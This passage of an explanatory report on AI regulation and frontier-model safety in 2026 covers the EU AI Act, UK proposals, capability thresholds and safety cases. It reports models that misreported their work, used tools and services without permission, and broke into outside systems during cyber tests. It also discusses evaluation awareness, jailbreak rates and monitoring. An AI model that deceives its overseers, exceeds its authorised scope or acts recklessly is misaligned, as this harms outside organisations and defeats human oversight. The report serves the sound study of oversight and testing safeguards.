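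Awareness may also be a weak remedy, as it was for Uber's trained operator. Article 14 directly addresses three of the conditions for effective oversight that her case illustrates, namely information, understanding and the power to intervene. It does not mention workload or set a minimum time for a decision, although a regulator could argue that oversight without enough time is not effective.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm each identification separately before anyone acts on it. Governments can make exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

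### Who checks the provider?

For most purposes listed in Annex III, including recruitment, *Article 43* requires providers to check their own systems without an outside assessor. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the steps. The provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documents, and verifies its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after release.

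Some biometric systems need approval from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Providers that have fully applied the relevant official standards can assess these systems themselves instead. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the checks that already exist for those products. A provider must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification.

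Self-assessment is cheaper and faster, and the developer usually knows the system best. But the developer also wants to sell the system, and it can produce the required documents while leaving out an important hazard, as X did with Grok in its risk reports. National authorities can investigate providers after release, and breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to recruitment and the other self-assessed uses, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors.

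### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Article 9 starts from a system's intended purpose. This suits a recruitment tool better than a model that can write poetry, software and legal advice, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

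In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, to help companies follow these rules. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should search methodically for systemic risks, considering what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how people might use it. They must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

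Developers then describe how each risk could lead to harm, test the model, and compare the results with limits they have set themselves. The code also calls for lighter tests at chosen points during development and a report to the Commission's AI Office before release. This gives developers a reason to look for problems during training, although much of the evidence can come only from a working model.

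Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety chapter, a few months before Grok users began making sexual images of strangers. Such abuse is not one of the four risks every signatory must consider, so a developer would have had to identify it through the broader search.

Signing a code of practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they follow the law, but does not create a legal presumption that they comply. The European Parliament and Council cited the limited legal effect of these codes when they removed the Commission's power to approve them through a binding act.

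### What compliance might cost

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500. Organisations using such systems would spend about €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight.

A supporting study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, gave a higher figure of about €29,000, or 17 per cent of the cost of the same average system. It assumed the developer was not already doing any of the required work. Setting up a new quality management system could cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. These estimates are the expected hours of work multiplied by typical wages, and real costs could differ considerably.

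The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, used the CEPS figures to argue in 2021 that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It also estimated that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. CEPS researchers replied that the 17 per cent figure was a maximum, because many companies already test and document their products, and that many would not need a completely new quality system. The reply is persuasive for a medical device manufacturer, but less so for a start-up selling its first recruitment tool.

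This disagreement greatly affects when a review pays for itself under the earlier calculation. At the top of the Commission's range, compliance and verification cost the provider €14,500. If this work has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a serious problem, it pays for itself when the problem would have caused more than €145,000 in harm and extra repairs. If the company must also spend €330,000 on a quality system for that one product, that threshold rises to about €3.4 million. A biased recruitment tool used by hundreds of employers might do that much harm, but one used by three small firms probably would not.

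No one has measured the benefits of the high-risk duties, such as fewer unfair rejections, injuries or wrongful arrests, because the duties do not yet apply. Measuring them will be hard even after the duties begin, since companies that prepare well may differ from others in many ways. In November 2025 the Commission predicted that its wider package of changes to digital rules would save organisations up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. This newer estimate also covers only costs, and it includes savings from changes to privacy, data and cybersecurity law.

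### The Digital Omnibus delay

Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, postponed them days before that date.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

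The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay: European bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies in detail how to comply, and some governments had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Starting on time would therefore have raised costs too much. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* likewise explains that the delay is meant to get standards and guidance to companies before the duties begin. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, had also asked for a two-year pause.

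Over a hundred civil society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package in November 2025, calling it the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Part of their objection concerned privacy law rather than the AI Act. But the delay leaves job applicants without the Act's high-risk protections for another 16 months, even though the amending law states that it does not aim to reduce protection.

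The lack of standards is a stronger reason to delay fines than to delay the work. The recruitment company can notice that its training labels reflect old prejudices without a European standard. But without one, it can't know how much testing a regulator will accept, so it might pay for the wrong tests or do them twice.

A transitional rule may do more lasting damage than the delay. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the new start date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The recruitment company could therefore avoid the duties for years by launching in November 2027. It would also have a reason to avoid major safety improvements later, because a significant design change would make the system subject to the full requirements.

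A new ban on systems that generate child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images already applies, and it creates another preventive duty. It covers products made for that purpose, and also systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent them. Those steps can include cleaning training data, teaching a model to refuse, and filtering its output. Providers must also take into account foreseeable attempts to get round the safeguards. A provider in xAI's position could no longer rely on fixing the problem after users had found it.

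### Proven harms or a duty to prevent harm

Some critics reject this approach and want governments to act mainly on harms that have already occurred. In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to try any new technology unless there is a compelling case that it will cause serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. Rules based on speculation may block useful products, and the lost benefits are hard to measure. On this view, existing discrimination law already gives a rejected applicant a remedy, and a regulator can act once there is evidence that a tool is biased.

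That remedy works poorly when people do not know they have suffered harm. An applicant whom the tool ranks 300th receives the same short rejection as every other rejected applicant and cannot compare her score with other people's. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights notes in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. It also objects that large developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify risks. An employer, for example, usually cannot inspect the recruitment company's training data.

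In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) proposed combining the two approaches. The committee wants targeted rules for known risks and a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. It also recommends digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and international cooperation, because it considers each approach too limited on its own.

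Britain has no law like the AI Act. In 2024, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced them (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing). Britain relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests models with their developers' voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the institute cannot insist on seeing a model before release or make a company act when they disagree about the model's safety.

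The committee lists ten gaps in British policy, including no requirement to provide safety evidence before release, no independent checks on companies' claims, and no power to halt a release. Closing these gaps would go further than the EU's rules for recruitment tools, whose providers mostly check themselves. The committee also wants clear definitions of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Without them, a general duty to prevent harm could leave developers as unsure of what to do as Article 9 does.

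Recent incidents offer some support for both parts of the committee's plan. In their summary of an international meeting of AI safety researchers in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. They also conclude that societies must prepare for failures and misuse, because prevention alone is not enough.

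The argument for waiting for proof is weakest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. The committee therefore calls for stronger safeguards before irreversible releases. But it acknowledges that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a global convention on AI safety.

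## Frontier models in 2026: a cancelled release and harm during testing

The EU's code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to set their own limits on risk, and several already had policies to do this. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a model shortly before its planned release because it had done badly in the company's safety tests. But in the same year, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real organisations' computer systems during tests, before the companies were considering whether to release them.

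### How a capability threshold works

Developers usually begin with a *threat scenario*, a description of how a model could contribute to severe harm. For example, a criminal gang without skilled hackers might use a model to break into an electricity company. The developer then sets a *capability threshold*, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to make the scenario realistic, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer can continue only with the safeguards it has set for that level.

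OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice without outside approval. A committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

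OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. A model also reaches it by being able to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

In early August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached this threshold. The company tightened security around the model before finishing the tests, a precaution similar to Anthropic's with Claude Opus 4. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

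OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra later that month. A threshold of this kind does not forbid a release, and OpenAI judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. It had also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of prompts designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some prompts still got past the model's own refusals, OpenAI also used separate filters and monitored accounts for misuse.

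### Safety engineers' objection

Testing a finished system against thresholds is only a small part of the safety work that aircraft makers and nuclear operators do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers borrow the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, like the one Waymo prepares for its cars. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that AI safety cases have left out most of the method.

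British nuclear engineers have used safety cases since 1965. In industries like nuclear power, engineers start a safety case when development begins and revise it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written safety cases about finished models. They test a model for dangerous behaviour, and if they find none, they argue that it is safe to release. The paper compares this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design. Engineers also run tests, such as firing birds at engines, but nobody would accept passing those tests as the main argument that an aircraft is safe.

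A safety case that began at the design stage would cover decisions such as what to leave out of the pretraining data and which architecture to use. Some architectures may perform better but make the model's reasoning harder to follow. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model's "monitorability", roughly how well an observer can detect bad behaviour from its reasoning and actions, had decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the model was ready to sell, engineers using the older method would have to explain why they accepted that loss.

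Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are worth copying. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites one critic, Greenblatt, who thinks they encourage poor reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The paper replies that a good safety case requires collecting evidence about risk throughout development. It agrees that bad safety cases are a concern. Engineers call these "paper safety" because they rubber-stamp a decision.

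OpenAI has accepted much of the objection. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to match, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

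That defence is reasonable for a model's abilities. No one can calculate what a model will do when it lacks permission to open a file, unlike the load a wing will bear, which an engineer can calculate. The defence is much weaker for the ordinary engineering around a model, such as which networks a test computer can reach. Engineers can check that before they know anything about the model's abilities, and this kind of engineering failed in several of the 2026 incidents.

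### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly after The Wall Street Journal reported the decision. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and might have announced it at its developer conference on 29 September. The model was meant for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where it would have carried out more complex tasks with less human help.

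OpenAI's staff had run *alignment tests* on the model, which check whether a model does what people intend. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), citing the Journal, reports that they found two main faults. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

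Each fault makes the other more dangerous. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser, to update a customer list. If the agent cannot open a file it needs, it could give up or ask for access. It could also use a password it has found in someone's email, then report only that the list is up to date. The manager is supposed to oversee the agent, but she would not know there was anything to object to.

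Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026), Jain describes a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a model meets an obstacle.

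A simple model of training, with invented numbers, shows why the balance is difficult. Say that an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task and 4 for stopping to ask. If it finishes by taking an unauthorised step and the grader notices, it loses 10 points instead. With d as the chance that the grader notices, breaking the rule earns on average

10(1 − d) − 10d = 10 − 20d

This is more than 4 whenever d is below 0.3, so the agent will learn to commit violations if the grader misses more than 70 per cent of them. Raising the penalty to 50 points means the grader has to catch only one violation in ten to prevent this. But if the grader also wrongly penalises 15 per cent of permitted work, finishing a permitted task earns an average of only 1 point under the heavier penalty, and the agent will learn to stop and ask even when it already has permission. OpenAI has not said that GPT-6.1 Astra's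 faults arose in this way, but the calculation is consistent with the trade-off Jain described.

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released ChatGPT's flattering update despite its testers' unease. The circumstances had also changed. The week before the cancellation, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions. Kobie lists breaches of an Australian health statistics site and of American government websites, and a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users. AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the day after the cancellation. These events make it hard to tell whether the same test results would have stopped a release in a quieter month.

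### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The next day it described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides them between research, internal use and customer use. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports the main measures for research: OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

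These measures limit what a badly behaved model can do, but they do not make it more honest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the new model Critical for cybersecurity, and High for biology and chemistry and for the ability to improve AI. These ratings measure what the model can do, but OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over what it tended to do, so they do not show whether OpenAI corrected the faults. A section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on "blocker deception" is more relevant. The name suggests misleading people about obstacles to a task, so OpenAI was evidently looking for at least one fault of this kind.

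OpenAI has not said how much the cancellation cost. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new Astra model, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out, but they could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The company lost whatever it had spent on work for the cancelled version that it could not reuse. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes "great cost and delays" to the company's wider safety work that summer. Monitoring alone adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

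### Early for users, late in development

The tests came early enough to prevent harm to the public. No business had come to depend on GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI had no customers to compensate or copies to recall.

The same tests came late for the engineers, because OpenAI had already trained the model. To correct a fault caused by the rewards, the company would have to change them and repeat some of the training. Checks at intervals during training, which the EU's code recommends, might have caught the problem when there was less training to repeat. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documents before a training run continues would also move the decision earlier.

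Yet OpenAI had already identified this hazard. On 1 September it said its work on GPT-6 Astra had focused on getting the model to respect restrictions and stay within its authorised scope, and it called the result its most aligned model to date. Less than four weeks later it cancelled the next version because of problems with honesty and scope. Knowing about the hazard in advance allowed OpenAI to test for it, but did not ensure that a safeguard that had worked in one version would still work after the next round of training.

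### When the test itself does harm

A cybersecurity test often gives a model a practice network and asks it to find a way in. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during such tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository where programmers download ready-made code.

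Anthropic reviewed the four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) and judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. British government testers reported another case, which the assessment did not cover.

The testers made a design error by letting two protections, the network's isolation and the model's own restraint, depend on one assumption. They assumed that the practice network was closed, so they let the model attack anything it found. They also told the model that nothing was real, which gave it less reason to hold back. When the assumption turned out to be false, both protections failed together. Safety engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and they look for it by asking what else would go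 wrong if a particular assumption were false.

A more careful model might have noticed the evidence and stopped, so Anthropic had good reason to treat the behaviour as a fault. But relying on a model's judgement, like relying on a person's care, ranks low in the hierarchy of controls. Physically separating the test from the internet ranks much higher, provided someone checks that the separation works.

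In a similar incident during the summer, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model was involved. Based on later tests, OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the intrusion. If so, the company protected outsiders better from its customers' use of its models than from its own tests.

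Testers have a reason to remove such safeguards, since they learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses every request. Uber also had a reason for switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. In both cases, the people who removed one protection needed to make sure that another would work. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on models in use inside the company and on its largest training runs, and had not monitored every test in which a model could use tools.

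The same hazard appeared at other companies. In August, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta had confirmed an intrusion by one of its models. In September, The Indian Express reported three intrusions by a Google model in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Four developers were affected in one year, so carelessness by a single team is an unlikely explanation.

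### A hazard analysis for testing

Developers usually test a model to find out whether releasing it would be dangerous. The 2026 incidents show that a test can itself harm people, including people with no connection to the developer, before anyone decides whether to release the model. Testing therefore needs its own hazard analysis.

Such an analysis would start from the loss, which is damage to an organisation outside the test. The hazard is that a model able to attack computer systems, with its usual refusals removed, can reach systems outside the test. Analysts could then use STPA's questions to work out how this might happen and what would stop it. The table pairs some answers with safeguards that OpenAI has adopted or begun to introduce since the Hugging Face incident.

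| What could go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Code written by the model gets out of its test environment | Stronger "sandboxes", sealed-off environments for running code that nobody has vetted |
| One faulty setting or compromised program opens a route to the internet | Several separate barriers, so that no single failure is enough |
| The test computer has access to systems it does not need | Fewer shared services and fewer permanent access rights |
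| The barriers weaken over time without anyone noticing | Constant simulated attacks on them |
| The model gets out and nobody sees it | Monitoring of every test and training run in which a capable model uses tools |

A team could specify most of these measures before training, because they require no knowledge of the particular model. On the day of the test, the team could check them by running a harmless program that tries to reach the internet and should fail.

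Human oversight is harder to design because agents act so quickly. Under the arrangements OpenAI described in August, it aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and if they couldn't, they had to pause the work. A model could therefore stay active for an hour after the system detected a problem, even if both targets were met. Like Uber's operator, staff had authority and information but perhaps not enough time. The automatic stop that OpenAI described in November is a better safeguard against a model reaching the internet because it doesn't have to wait for anyone to read an alert.

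The analysis should also cover what happens to the victims afterwards. An organisation that does not know about an intrusion cannot check for damage or close the security gap. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the breach there. A test plan could name the person who must inform outsiders and set a deadline for doing so, and deciding this in advance takes almost no effort.

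### What a good test result can hide

Better-run tests would still give incomplete evidence about how a model behaves outside them. OpenAI based one of its tests on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the original cybersecurity test and placed *honeypots*, or baits, nearby, so that a model could try to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

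That is a large improvement, but a result of zero does not mean that the behaviour never occurs. If testers see no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 300 trials, the rate could be as high as 1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 failures a day if customers gave the model a million comparable tasks daily. A few hundred trials can rule out common faults, but ruling out rare ones takes far more.

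The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and may behave better as a result. OpenAI acknowledges in its report on GPT-6 Astra that this limits what its alignment tests can establish. In Anthropic's incidents the effect seems to have been the opposite, since models that had been told they were in a simulation acted recklessly in the real world. A developer therefore needs to know how a model behaves when it treats the consequences as real, which is difficult to test safely.

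For this reason, OpenAI argues for releasing models in small steps. In an account quoted by IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI says it first gave one model to a limited group inside the company. Staff found problems that the tests had missed, paused access, improved the tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. This follows Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable. But this approach works only if the first step is safe, and the intrusions of 2026 came from models that had not yet reached the public.

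### Thresholds for a moving target

Model capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, as METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 publicly available models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and METR found that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

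Testing models on longer tasks takes more work, because someone has to write the tasks and skilled people have to attempt them for comparison. If three people each attempt 50 tasks, and each task takes 27 hours, they need about 4,000 hours in total, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. At the current pace, the time horizon would grow about a hundredfold in that time. A team can split the work among many people, but it cannot reuse the same tasks for long.

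GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on a short public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, so the test can no longer measure improvement in later models. OpenAI was also concerned that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data. It built a replacement test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, but with so few, each flaw accounts for five percentage points of the score.

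A threshold set in advance is useful only if the developer can tell whether a model has crossed it. When the tests are unclear, the developer can apply the stricter safeguards anyway, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary, but the developer avoids waiting for proof while a dangerous model is already running in its own research systems.

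Developers also need to start work on safeguards well before a model reaches the threshold. Suppose a company needs six months to build them, and the dangerous ability grows as fast as METR's time horizon. The ability would roughly triple in those six months, so the company would have to begin when its models were less than a third of the way to the threshold. No one knows whether skill at cyberattacks or biology grows that smoothly, and if it comes in jumps, starting even at a third of the way could be too late.
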